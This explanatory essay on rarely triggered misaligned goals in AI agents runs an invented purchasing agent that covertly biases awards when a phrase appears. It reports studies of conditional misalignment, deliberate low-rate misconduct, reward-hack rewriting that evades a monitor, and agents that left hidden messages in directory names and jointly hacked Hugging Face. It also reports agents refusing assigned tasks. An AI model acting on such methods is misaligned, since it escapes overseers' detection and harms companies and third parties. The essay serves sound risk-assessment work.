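# Responsibility and risk assessment for goals an AI model expresses only in rare contexts

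## What is a rarely triggered goal, and whose could it be?

A rarely triggered goal is an aim that an AI model pursues when an uncommon cue or situation is present, and shows no sign of at other times. The trigger could be a word, a file format, a date, a type of customer, or a broader circumstance, such as having access to a payment system while nobody is watching. Somebody may have planted the trigger, or it may have arisen in training without anyone wanting it.

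Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which produce text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a list of possibilities weighted by probability. A developer first trains such a model on an enormous body of text, then trains it further to act as a helpful assistant within certain rules. Many of these assistants now work as agents, which open files, run programs and place orders with little supervision. Researchers call a model misaligned when its aims or conduct go against what its developers intended or what a reasonable person would accept, and they usually do not count honest mistakes.

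A model that almost always behaves well but behaves badly when triggered can be described as having a harmful goal on which it seldom acts, or as a fine model with a fragment that has the goal. A fragment is a part or mode of the system, such as a persona or a sub-agent, that becomes active only under certain conditions. Attribution is the decision about which of these has the goal. Philosophers have views on attribution, but safety assessors also make this decision, often in a definition near the start of a document, and parts of their risk estimates then depend on it.

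### An invented purchasing agent

Suppose a large company uses a language model agent to do its purchasing. The agent handles 10 million tasks a day, and in each it compares the offers on a tender and recommends one. When the tender contains a certain phrase, which happens in one task in a million, the agent covertly favours one supplier by scoring its offer somewhat higher than it deserves and writing a plausible reason for the choice. That makes about ten biased recommendations a day, or some 3,650 a year. The agent does the other 9,999,990 daily tasks honestly and well.

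Now suppose the company has a second agent with no trigger. In every task, whatever the tender contains, this agent has a one-in-a-million chance of favouring the same supplier, because a language model draws its words at random from a distribution and occasionally draws unlikely ones. It also produces about ten crooked recommendations a day, so an accountant looking at the yearly totals could not tell the two agents apart.

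A rerun could. Take a tender that went wrong and have the agent do it again a hundred times. The first agent favours the supplier a hundred times out of a hundred. The second almost certainly never does it again, since the chance of even one repeat in a hundred runs is about one in ten thousand. What differs is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour when someone samples it once. For a single trigger the arithmetic is short:

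overall frequency = share of tasks that contain the trigger × elicitation probability

The first agent meets its triggering situation one time in a million and always acts on it, while the second could act in any situation but does so only one time in a million. A third agent might respond to a phrase found in one tender in ten thousand, and then only one time in a hundred, which gives the same overall rate. It makes sense to speak of a trigger only when some feature of the input makes a difference. The second agent's lapses may do as much damage, but they look more like slips than like a dormant aim because nothing in the situation brings them out.

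Real models tend to mix the two kinds of rarity. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless. They then asked the models matched pairs of questions, one plain and one that mentioned the sea or fishing, and sampled 100 answers to each. When a fifth of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. It gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions. The cue therefore mattered, but more than 90% of answers were harmless even when it was present.

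Getting no misaligned answers in a hundred tries at one question only rules out, at the 95% confidence level, a true rate above about 3%. A second experiment by the same group gives stronger evidence. The group trained models on a mix of insecure program code and ordinary helpful conversation. When a fifth of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%, but only if the instructions told the model to format its answer as Python text. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when nine-tenths of the mix was insecure code. An ordinary formatting request worked as a trigger because it resembled the context of the insecure code examples.

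A model might also keep its misconduct rare on purpose. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that does harm at a very low but non-zero rate to evade auditors. Anthropic tested whether models could act at such a rate, using a harmless action. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, could keep to a prescribed low rate if the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a long random identifier. In more realistic settings, without such a source or a suggested method, every model tested fell to a rate of zero, though Anthropic could not rule out that a model had underperformed deliberately. A model that uses an identifier to decide when to act is responding to a trigger, since its decision depends on the input, but its behavior would still look random to an auditor who did not know the rule.

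### When does a pattern count as a goal?

The fish experiments show misaligned answers, but evidence of a goal would also need some sign that the behaviour is directed at an outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a formal definition of this by MacDermott and colleagues. A decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function (a scoring of outcomes) to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it optimises that function. A stock example is a mouse in a maze. If the mouse turns towards the cheese at junction after junction, we can predict its turns by supposing that it is trying to reach the cheese. That supposition doesn't help us predict the turns of a mouse that wanders at random.

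When this is applied to the purchasing agent, the result depends on which tasks are included. The hypothesis that the agent aims to enrich the favoured supplier fits poorly over all 10 million tasks, because in nearly every tender where another firm has the better offer, the agent recommends that firm. Over the ten tasks with the phrase, the hypothesis fits very well. A third hypothesis, that the agent aims at the supplier's profit where the phrase appears and at good value everywhere else, fits all 10 million tasks.

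The underlying difficulty, which Rajcic and Søgaard call granularity, is how to distinguish being directed at a goal from being directed at a more finely specified version of it. They ask, for example, whether wanting cheese and olives, but not cheese on its own, counts as wanting cheese. Similarly, the purchasing agent could be said to want the supplier to win and the phrase to be present, but never just the supplier to win. We can assign that complicated, conditional goal to the whole model, but if we insist that goals be simple, we need a second owner to hold this one. The granularity of the goal therefore trades off against the size of the owner, and the record of behaviour does not settle which combination to choose.

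They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system it describes. They raise the same concern about attempts to find goals in a network's internal states, because those attempts also assume that one can list goals and tell them apart. This seems right as a warning against expecting a probe to identify a goal's true owner. But some attributions still fit better than others. If the supplier gets ten undeserved contracts tomorrow, a description that predicted ten is better than one that predicted none.

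### The candidate owners

There are at least four things to which one could assign the purchasing agent's goal.

- The trained model, meaning the one set of numerical weights that handles every task. On this reading it has a bad aim with a narrow condition attached.
- A persona or sub-agent that the phrase brings into play. It wants the supplier to win, and the assistant that does the other tasks wants nothing of the kind.
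- One computation in one context, that is, the processing that tips the recommendation in this particular tender. There are about ten such computations a day, and one need not suppose that any lasting thing stands behind them.
- The deployed system: the model together with its instructions, its tools, the filters and logs around it and the employees who check its work. If the company strips the phrase from incoming tenders, the model is exactly as it was but the deployed system no longer favours anybody.

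One reason a philosopher might pick the fragment is how language models learn. A model trained on the writing of millions of people can continue a text in any number of voices, and the polite assistant is one of them. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that we understand a chatbot as playing a character. We can then talk about what the character believes and wants in everyday terms without claiming that the underlying model has beliefs and wants like a person's. On this view, the phrase in the tender makes the model switch to the role of the corrupt buyer, and attributing his greed to the model would be as odd as attributing a villain's greed to the actor who plays him.

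The results with fish and Python strings lend this some support. Dubiński and colleagues write of "conditional personas", and interpret the models as having entirely different personas depending on cues that look insignificant. But they measured how often answers were misaligned under different prompts, and a single model with conditional habits would produce the same percentages.

Another approach starts from interpretationism, the view that to have a belief or desire is, roughly, to behave in ways that the belief or desire makes best sense of. *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, applies this view to language models. Interpretationism does not by itself favour attributing the goal to a fragment of the agent, because it leaves open which unit to interpret. But a desire to enrich the supplier makes sense of ten tasks a day and none of the other 9,999,990, which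 supports interpreting the fragment separately. If the desire also never competes with the agent's other aims, never affects its other work and leaves no trace in its plans, then the case for treating the fragment as a separate small agent has some plausibility.

But conditional goals are ordinary. If a cashier steals only when the camera is off, we say that he wants the money and is careful, and we don't need to suppose there is a second cashier inside him. The purchasing agent might be like that, but the ten bad recommendations would be the same either way. The two cases would differ in what goes on during the honest tasks. If the agent is quietly looking for openings all day and takes the phrase as a sign that nobody will review the tender, the cashier is the better comparison. If nothing like that happens outside the ten tasks, the fragment looks more plausible.

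### The owners that assessors already use

This contrast between the careful cashier and the separate fragment is close to one in Anthropic's risk assessments. A heading in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) put "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals" next to "limited context-dependent misalignment", and the April update defines the two kinds of misalignment. In coherent misalignment, the assistant is well described as a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent, and misaligned computations help cause most of what it does, even if it is careful enough that little of this shows. In context-dependent misalignment, the assistant is better described as a number of "conditionally-elicited sub-agents", at least one of them misaligned, and it may be "genuinely safe and aligned" outside the contexts that elicit a misaligned one.

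So the April text describes a spectrum of possible owners for a goal, from a whole agent to a fragment. At the fragment end, Anthropic puts misalignment that a single unique prompt elicits with low probability. This example combines a rare prompt with a rare response to that prompt. As a rough measure of coherence, Anthropic suggests the fraction of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation, assuming perfect interpretability (methods that let us see everything a network is computing). It adds in a footnote that even then, identifying which reasoning is misaligned may not be trivial.

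The purchasing agent shows how much hangs on that footnote. Something in the agent has to respond to the phrase when it comes, and plausibly the same machinery is at work, with a negative result, in all the tasks where it does not. Is a check for the phrase that comes up empty a misaligned computation? If it is, the agent has misaligned computations in every task it handles and starts to look coherent by April's measure. If only the scoring that follows a positive check counts, the agent sits at one input in a million, almost as far towards the context-dependent end as one can get. (Strictly, the measure concerns possible inputs, and the example only fixes how often the phrase occurs in actual tenders. Those two fractions could be very different.)

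The same document also implicitly treats the deployed system as an owner. A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds, and Anthropic assesses these separately. It looks at alignment to judge how likely an attempt is, and at monitoring and security to judge how likely an attempt is to succeed. The likelihood of an attempt depends on the model or some part of it, while the likelihood of success depends on everything the company has built around the model.

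Section 2.5 of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* redefines misalignment, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, summarizes the new definitions in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Misalignment is now "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it influences the output, or could plausibly do so, and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's written statement of how its models should behave). A computation can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it. Scheming within a single step of processing counts, for example, even when the resulting text looks harmless.

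This basic definition no longer refers to agents or sub-agents, so an assessor can call each of the purchasing agent's ten daily decisions to inflate a score misaligned without first deciding whether a persona or the whole model made it. But the definition gives no basis for treating the ten misaligned computations as instances of one goal. An assessor who wants to know whether tomorrow's ten decisions will favour the same supplier, or whether a different phrase would trigger the same favouritism, has to add something to the definition that persists from task to task.

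The August report brings some of this back through further terms, and here it separates two things that April's measure had joined. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, misalignment is coherent if it is directed at achieving some goal or set of preferences that we disfavour. It is pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that one would expect it to turn up in training or evaluation, and context-dependent if its conditions are narrow enough that training and evaluation could plausibly miss it. Coherence now concerns how organised the misconduct is, and pervasiveness how widely it occurs. A purchasing agent could have any combination of them:

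| | Pervasive | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | It tilts its scoring towards one supplier in most tenders and hides the tilt | It does the same, but only when the phrase is in the tender |
| Not coherent | It cuts corners of many unrelated kinds in most tenders | The phrase sets off erratic misconduct that serves no common end |

The agent in the running example belongs in the upper right-hand cell. It had no natural place in April's scheme, because its consistent aim placed it towards one end of the spectrum and its one-in-a-million trigger placed it towards the other. The August vocabulary is better here because it separates whether misconduct has a steady aim from how often it occurs. Each can affect the harm. For instance, an agent with one steady aim may be able to make small actions add up over time.

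The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent goals has a weakness. As thezvi objects, the context might be that the model is confident it is neither in training nor under evaluation, or that it has the leverage to gain a great deal. He doubts that the distinction reflects a real division. His first example fits both categories. A goal that appears whenever the model believes its situation is real would be active across most ordinary use, and so across a broad range of inputs, as a pervasive goal is. Yet testing could miss it entirely, as it could miss a context-dependent goal. A goal triggered by a phrase in a tender is easier to classify because the phrase is rare in both testing and use. The objection therefore counts less against the terms themselves than against taking "context-dependent" to mean "seldom".

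How these terms are defined matters because other people have to work with them. The August report makes separate claims about pervasive and context-dependent misalignment before concluding that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Reviewers in that position can dispute the categories, but they cannot use the underlying records to re-sort the cases.

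### Three uses of attribution

People ask whose goal it is for at least three purposes, and the purposes make different demands on the answer.

The first is to estimate risk. The company wants to know how many contracts will go to the wrong firm next year and whether something worse could happen. Attributing the goal to an owner is useful here if it improves the prediction. Treating the ten computations a day as the owner is enough for a forecast as long as tenders stay as they are. If the company is about to let the agent negotiate prices or sign contracts, it matters much more whether the phrase triggers a narrow scoring habit or something that would pursue the supplier's interest with any tools it had.

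Philosophers distinguish attributability, which is whether an act expresses the agent's own values, from accountability, which is whether someone may be called to answer for it. They disagree about how both apply to people with divided motives. A firm that lost a tender it should have won wants someone to answer for the loss. Even if everyone agreed that the greed was a persona's, the firm could not seek compensation from a persona. It could seek compensation from the company that deployed the agent or the developer that trained it, and whether either owes anything may depend more on what they knew or could have found out than on the model's inner structure.

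An engineer repairing the system has to decide whether to filter the phrase out of incoming tenders, train the model further, or take it out of service and start from an earlier version. For this purpose, the useful owner of the goal is the part of the system where a change would stop the behaviour. A filter is enough if only that phrase triggers the behaviour. If other wordings also trigger it, the filter only hides the problem, and the engineer has reason to look at the model as a whole.

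The answers can differ without contradiction. For the same ten tenders, the company might forecast its losses by counting computations, accept liability for the deployed system and retrain the whole model. But it cannot assume that an argument that works for one purpose also works for the others. Even if someone could show that the goal belongs to a persona, that would not settle how much the persona will cost, who pays, or whether another phrase will bring it back.

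## Does the risk depend on whose goal it is?

A short calculation suggests that it does not. The harm to expect from some kind of misconduct over a day or a year is:

expected harm = number of attempts × average harm of a successful attempt × share of attempts that nobody prevents

Suppose each biased recommendation costs the purchasing company $5,000, because it pays too much or gets worse goods. If nobody catches them, ten a day cost $50,000, or about $18 million a year. If reviewers catch and reverse half, the daily loss falls to $25,000. The formula has no term for whose goal it is, so someone who thinks the goal belongs to a persona gets the same figure as someone who thinks it belongs to the whole model. The loss would also be the same if there were no goal and a bug in the scoring software tilted ten recommendations a day.

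Anthropic's August report factors risk in a similar way, and thezvi calls the result an accounting identity. He accepts that it is true, but he doesn't know how anyone would add up the expected harm of individual computations, or how to use the total. The calculation for the purchasing agent was easy only because the example supplied all three numbers, whereas an assessor has to predict them, usually for a period in which the model will get new tasks and tools. Whose goal it is could be evidence about those numbers, even though it isn't one of them. Similarly, an insurer pays the same for ten fires whether an arsonist or bad wiring caused them, but would set next year's premium differently.

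Anthropic argued in its April update that severity tends to rise with coherence. Its four reasons concern access to the best opportunities, the way small acts add up, concealment learned in training, and the use of agents to check one another.

### Access to the best opportunities

A goal that is active on most inputs will be active when there is a chance to do serious damage, while a goal that needs a rare trigger may not be. Anthropic thinks this matters most for harms like the sabotage of important research, where most of the damage may come from a few critical moments.

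The effect can be very large. Suppose ten of the day's 10 million tenders are for huge contracts, on each of which a biased award would cost $5 million. If the phrase is unrelated to contract size, each of those ten has a one-in-a-million chance of containing it, so together they add only $50 to the expected daily loss. An agent that favours the supplier on exactly those ten contracts, whether or not they contain the phrase, also acts ten times a day, but it costs the company $50 million a day.

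Both agents are equally context-dependent, since each misbehaves in one task in a million, but a narrow trigger protects the company only if it is unrelated to the stakes. This is a problem for Anthropic's first reason, and it strengthens thezvi's suggestion that having leverage might itself be the trigger. He doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than misalignment that doesn't depend on context, and thinks it might be more dangerous.

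Anthropic notes that situations that look like good opportunities to carry out a harmful task may also tend to bring out a model's propensity to do it. Some misaligned habits survive from early training or arise by accidental generalisation. Anthropic thinks the main risk from these habits comes from rare actions whose triggers happen to coincide with good opportunities. It expects such coincidences to be uncommon but possible.

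How often a trigger coincides with high stakes probably depends on where the trigger came from. There is no obvious reason why a cue like the Python formatting in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues should turn up more often when much is at stake. But someone who plants a trigger can choose a cue that appears in valuable contracts. A link to the stakes could also arise without anyone planting the trigger. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that an AI might consider ambitious strategies only once it is clearly at work in the real world, with more computing power within reach and more room for politicking.

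A model that waits for good opportunities also has to recognise them. Anthropic tested this with SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without detection. It told Claude Mythos Preview to attempt only the side tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed. Under the most effective prompt, the model attempted only one task and succeeded about 35% of the time, much more often than usual. But the same prompt lowered its success rate in a second test, Minimal-LinuxBench. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model could not reliably judge when to act. The evidence is weak, as Anthropic admits, because neither test resembled the opportunities it was worried about. It also does not apply to a planted trigger, because whoever planted the trigger has already decided when the model should act.

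### Small acts that add up

The second reason is that a goal active on many inputs can do a lot of small harm, which might add up to something catastrophic. This doesn't require coherence, since the purchasing agent's 3,650 biased awards a year add up to $18 million even if no two of the computations behind them are related.

A coherent agent could coordinate its actions over time, for example by loosening a technical requirement in March so that the favoured supplier is the only firm to qualify in June. An agent whose goal appears only with the trigger phrase could not count on this, since the goal would probably be absent in June. Anthropic makes exceptions for cases where the trigger is reliably present in many similar contexts, or where the misaligned behaviour gains control over what the model reads later.

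The second exception can quickly increase the number of biased awards. Suppose that whenever the agent makes a biased award, it also files a template containing the phrase, and that the template ends up in R later tenders on average. Each original trigger then leads to 1 + R + R² + … biased awards, or 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1. The ten awards a day become twenty if R is 0.5 and a hundred if R is 0.9. If R reaches 1, the number keeps growing until somebody intervenes or the agent runs out of tenders. These increases happen even though the goal is as narrow as before and the model's response to any given tender hasn't changed.

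A narrow goal makes coordination harder, but how much harder depends on both the model and the company's filing system. An assessor therefore can't determine R just from knowing that the goal belongs to a fragment.

### Concealment learned in training

Anthropic's third reason concerns the share of attempts that nobody prevents. Misalignment that appears on many inputs will probably also appear during training, where the developer penalises what it notices, so any that survives is more likely to be careful or covert. If a goal never came up in training, the developer had no chance to penalise it, so the model might pursue it openly and be easier to catch.

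Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high training score without doing the task properly, so that its training monitor would be less likely to flag them. With a single attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that threshold. Anthropic does not train its models against this monitor and considers the repeated version of the test unrealistically hard. Still, the result supports the general idea that behaviour becomes harder to detect when it is repeatedly exposed to an overseer's feedback.

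Openness would limit the money lost to the purchasing agent's bias. If reviewers read a random 1% of its recommendations and the bias is obvious to anyone who reads one, they will find it after about a hundred biased awards, or $500,000. If the agent writes a plausible reason each time, as in the example, reviewers may read a biased recommendation and approve it. But a narrow trigger doesn't guarantee openness. Under Anthropic's definition of context-dependent misalignment, the triggered behaviour can be careful and covert, and someone who plants a trigger can also train the model to conceal the behaviour.

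But as Anthropic points out, an alignment assessment is also more likely to find a goal before release if more inputs bring it out. A model with a narrow trigger might do well even on hostile, high-stakes tests, because it really is aligned on almost all of them. For narrow misalignment, Anthropic therefore relies less on its audits and more on monitoring and a trial period of real use inside the company.

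A coherent goal would do more harm if assessments missed it, but they are also more likely to catch it. As an illustration, suppose that coherent and narrow goals are equally likely to arise, and that a narrow one would do 1 unit of harm and a coherent one 100. If assessments catch 99.5% of coherent goals and 10% of narrow ones, the expected remaining harm is 0.5 units from coherent goals and 0.9 from narrow ones. If they catch only 95% of coherent goals, the harm from those rises to 5 units. Nobody knows the real catch rates well enough to say which case is closer, so an assessor can't tell where most of the remaining risk lies from the correlation between coherence and severity alone.

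### Copies that check one another

The last of the four reasons is that an agent that is very rarely misaligned can help supervise other agents. Anthropic adds the condition that the agents' failures should be independent, and for a rarely triggered goal, this is the part of the argument most likely to fail.

Suppose the company has a second copy of its agent check every recommendation. If the agent is the one described earlier, which has no trigger and lapses at random, the chance that both copies lapse on the same tender is one in a trillion. At 10 million tenders a day, one biased award would go undetected about every 270 years, and the expected loss would fall from $50,000 a day to five cents.

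Adding a second copy removes practically all of the harm in the other case, but none of it for the agent with the phrase. Both copies have the same weights and read the same tender, so whenever the phrase triggers the goal in the first copy, it also triggers it in the second. The company still loses $50,000 a day, and adding another hundred copies would not help.

The risk here depends on whether the failures have a common cause. That depends on the model and on what the checker sees, and the company can find it out without settling whether a persona or the whole model owns the goal. To make a shared failure less likely, the company could show the checker only the prices and specifications, without the text that contains the phrase. It could also use a different developer's model, although models trained on much of the same public text might share some triggers. Describing the goal as belonging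 to a fragment of the model can lead people to picture a rare, separate agent and assume that another copy of the model doesn't have one.

### An outsider learns the phrase

All the calculations so far assumed that the phrase appears in one task in a million. That rate is a property of the company's tenders, not of the model, and other people can change it.

Suppose a salesman at the favoured supplier learns the phrase and gets it into 1% of tenders. The model is the same one the company assessed, but the agent now makes 100,000 biased recommendations a day instead of ten, and the daily loss rises from $50,000 to $500 million. Somebody would presumably notice a loss that large. To avoid detection, the salesman could get the phrase into only one tender in 100,000. That would lead to 100 biased awards a day and a daily loss of $500,000, still ten times the original.

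He could not do this with the agent that lapses at random, since no phrase triggers its lapses. Given 10 million tenders a day, that agent will produce about ten such acts at most, while the agent with the phrase could produce 10 million. The maximum depends on the elicitation probability, so an agent that responds to its trigger one time in a hundred would produce at most 100,000 acts a day, even if it now produces ten like the others.

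Risk assessments can easily miss a salesman who exploits a bias that a model acquired by accident. Anthropic's April threat model covers harm that an AI causes autonomously and leaves out intentional misuse. The salesman fits neither category cleanly, because he misuses the model intentionally but relies on misalignment it already had. An estimate that multiplies today's trigger frequency by today's losses would be too low if someone like him found the trigger phrase.

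Thezvi's other example of a trigger is the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, which can change how often the goal is expressed without any outsider acting. If the purchasing agent favoured the supplier whenever it rated a tender as almost certainly real, and it did so about a third of the time, it would make over 3 million biased recommendations a day, even if few had turned up in testing.

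### Does a rare goal spread?

The argument that a fragment is less dangerous assumes that it does not spread. Redwood Research's essay is mainly about how it could. An AI could start a deployment with largely benign motives, and then one instance (a single running copy) could pick up an ambitious goal from some unusual input. Because more labour helps with almost any long-term goal, that instance would have a reason to convert other instances to its goal. It might do this through shared code or memory files, or by tampering with the instructions that other instances receive. The essay describes this as the most plausible near-term route to a consistently misaligned AI, because the goal would not need to have survived an audit. It also judges such spread quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

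The essay's real-world example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. The trait first appeared by chance, then spread without any plan as the model's public posts became available for it to read.

A test that Anthropic reported in April points to a similar mechanism on a smaller scale. An outside partner had an early version of Mythos Preview continue a research session that already contained small acts of sabotage. The model was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Earlier misconduct in the input can therefore make further misconduct more likely. But the partner had written the earlier sabotage into the session, so the test doesn't show how often such a history would arise on its own.

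Anthropic argued that spread would be hard inside the company. Instances can mostly communicate only in text, which monitors or employees read. If an unusual instruction reached hundreds of instances over a few days, someone would probably see it, and a first attempt might well fail and reveal the problem. Redwood Research largely agreed about Mythos Preview, but objected that the rest of Anthropic's assessment never addressed the issue. It also warned that attempts might cluster at moments when they could succeed, because an AI might not try without a good opportunity.

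In an episode from Anthropic's August report, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and nobody realised until a manual review three days later, according to a news article carried by the brokerage Webull. The task, going by thezvi's heading for it, was to find innovative misalignment techniques, so the refusals need not have come from a harmful aim. Such a refusal could spread through a shared notebook if one agent wrote down its reasons and others read and followed them. But copies of a model can also refuse separately, because they have the same dispositions and face the same task, so agreement among the agents is not enough to show that the refusal spread. Either way, the episode shows that a change in what agents do can last through several rounds of work before a person looks.

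The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was much larger and is much better documented, chiefly in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into using the intended flaw, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. One found that it could create directories in a software cache that other agents also used, and started leaving messages as directory names.

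Others found the messages and replied. Within three hours 53 agents had posted, and over the following days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. That proportion probably understates how readily agents joined, because the 1,200 include agents that were not active at the time. Of the 533 agents that were active then and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in quickly, though some perhaps only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR describes only one agent that refused to take part at all.

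This is strong evidence that copies of a model in the same situation tend to do the same thing, which matters to the purchasing company. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. It also shows that one agent's output can become the next agent's trigger, as with the template that keeps putting the phrase into new tenders. The board grew partly because OpenAI kept launching batches of agents, so one can't estimate R from its growth curve. But an estimate based on agents working alone would have missed what they did together.

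The incident is weaker evidence that a goal can pass from a corrupted fragment to copies that would otherwise have been fine, because most of these agents had arrived with the same problem and the same wish to get round it. METR had software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in getting at the scorer or learning about it. Only 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The board seems to have channelled a disposition the agents already shared rather than given them a new one. Rerunning the same agents with and without the board would help settle the matter, but METR could not query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

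METR's investigators also ran into the problem of using copies of a model to check its work. The records were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing agent did not plainly identify this as deceptive, and a second reviewing agent suggested that the first might have been too severe. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying, but a reviewer that favours the agent it is checking is not much better for the company than one that lies.

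Rare but serious misconduct can also stay within one instance. Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises, and found that each involved a single instance that never tried to coordinate with other agents. The models stuck to the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop. Thezvi counts 141,006 times that Claude had unintended access to the open internet in such an evaluation, including three when it hacked real websites, or about one in 47,000. These incidents don't show what the same models would have done if they had found a message board.

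None of this is direct evidence about a fragment that is truly cut off, with no memory shared between tasks and no way to affect later inputs. Such a fragment has no way to spread, but it is hard to know whether a fragment is really cut off. OpenAI intended its agents to be cut off too, but they communicated through folder names.

### When the owner can be left out

If the company only wants to know what it lost last year, it can ignore the goal's owner. It can also ignore the owner when forecasting next month's losses, provided it has a good count of past cases, the tenders, permissions and reviewers stay the same, and it has reason to think no outsider knows the phrase. Under those conditions, the record already contains anything the owner could have told the company.

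Once something is about to change, the same record supports very different forecasts. The two purchasing agents compare as follows:

| Situation | Daily loss, agent triggered by the phrase | Daily loss, agent that lapses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Twice as many tenders of the same kind | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| A second copy checks each award | $50,000 | 5 cents |
| An outsider puts the phrase in 1% of tenders | $500 million | $50,000 |

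To fill in such a table, the company needs to know what triggers the behaviour, how reliably the trigger works, and whether the copies share the behaviour, but it doesn't need a theory of personas.

Knowing whose goal it is would still help the company assess the risk. If it had good evidence that the goal belonged to a fragment in the demanding sense, with no influence on any task without the phrase, it could lower its estimate of the chance that the agent is looking for opportunities to pursue the goal or preparing to pursue it later. But it could not expect less harm from the salesman or trust a second copy more. If the evidence instead pointed to something like the careful cashier, the $50,000 a day would be a poor guide to what the agent would do once it could sign contracts.

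## Why can no audit try every trigger?

The company could answer most of its questions about risk if it knew what triggers the bias. The direct way to find out would be to run the agent on every possible trigger before it handles any real tenders. There are four obstacles. There are far too many inputs to try, a clean test record is weak evidence about rare events, anyone who plants a trigger may be able to hide it with cryptography, and a model that recognises a test may behave well because of it. Each obstacle depends on its own assumptions, so a method that overcomes one may not help with the others.

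### Too many phrases to try

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. If the list has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible ten-token phrases. A tender of 10,000 tokens contains nearly 10,000 such phrases. If the agent spent a whole day on test tenders, its 10 million tasks would cover at most about 10¹¹ phrases. At that rate, covering them all would take about 10³⁹ days.

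Most of those phrases are gibberish that an auditor could reasonably skip. If one in 10³⁰ is something a person might write, 10²⁰ phrases remain, and the agent would need a billion days, or about 2.7 million years, to try them all. The bias could also depend on something other than a short phrase, such as two clauses at opposite ends of a long document, a tool's output, or something the user mentioned an hour earlier. If the elicitation probability is low, the agent would have to run each phrase more than once.

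The calculation assumes that the auditor has to try each phrase separately. Engineers who see a bridge hold forty tonnes can infer that it will hold thirty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that such inferences are unsafe for software, because its outputs need not change smoothly with its inputs. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and testers usually have no equivalent of a load that they could increase until it fails.

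A language model's trigger can be broad or narrow. The models trained on poisonous fish recipes also gave misaligned answers about making money in the maritime industry, so an auditor could have discovered the problem without asking for a recipe. But a model could also respond to one exact string and to nothing similar. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, but an auditor might still find the trigger with a cleverer method.

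### What clean runs can rule out

An auditor who can't try every input can try a random sample. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen task ends in misconduct. If the tasks are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p after n clean runs, the auditor looks for the value at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

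Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the source of the earlier figure of 3% for a hundred clean answers.

Suppose the company audits its purchasing agent with 10,000 runs. The phrase appears in one tender in a million, so the audit has about a 1% chance of including it at all. If every run is clean, the upper bound on the rate of biased awards is 3 in 10,000. At 10 million tasks a day, a rate that high would mean 3,000 biased awards and a loss of $15 million a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company needs 3 million clean runs. The agent that the phrase triggers would probably fail such an audit, since 3 million ordinary tenders contain the phrase three times on average.

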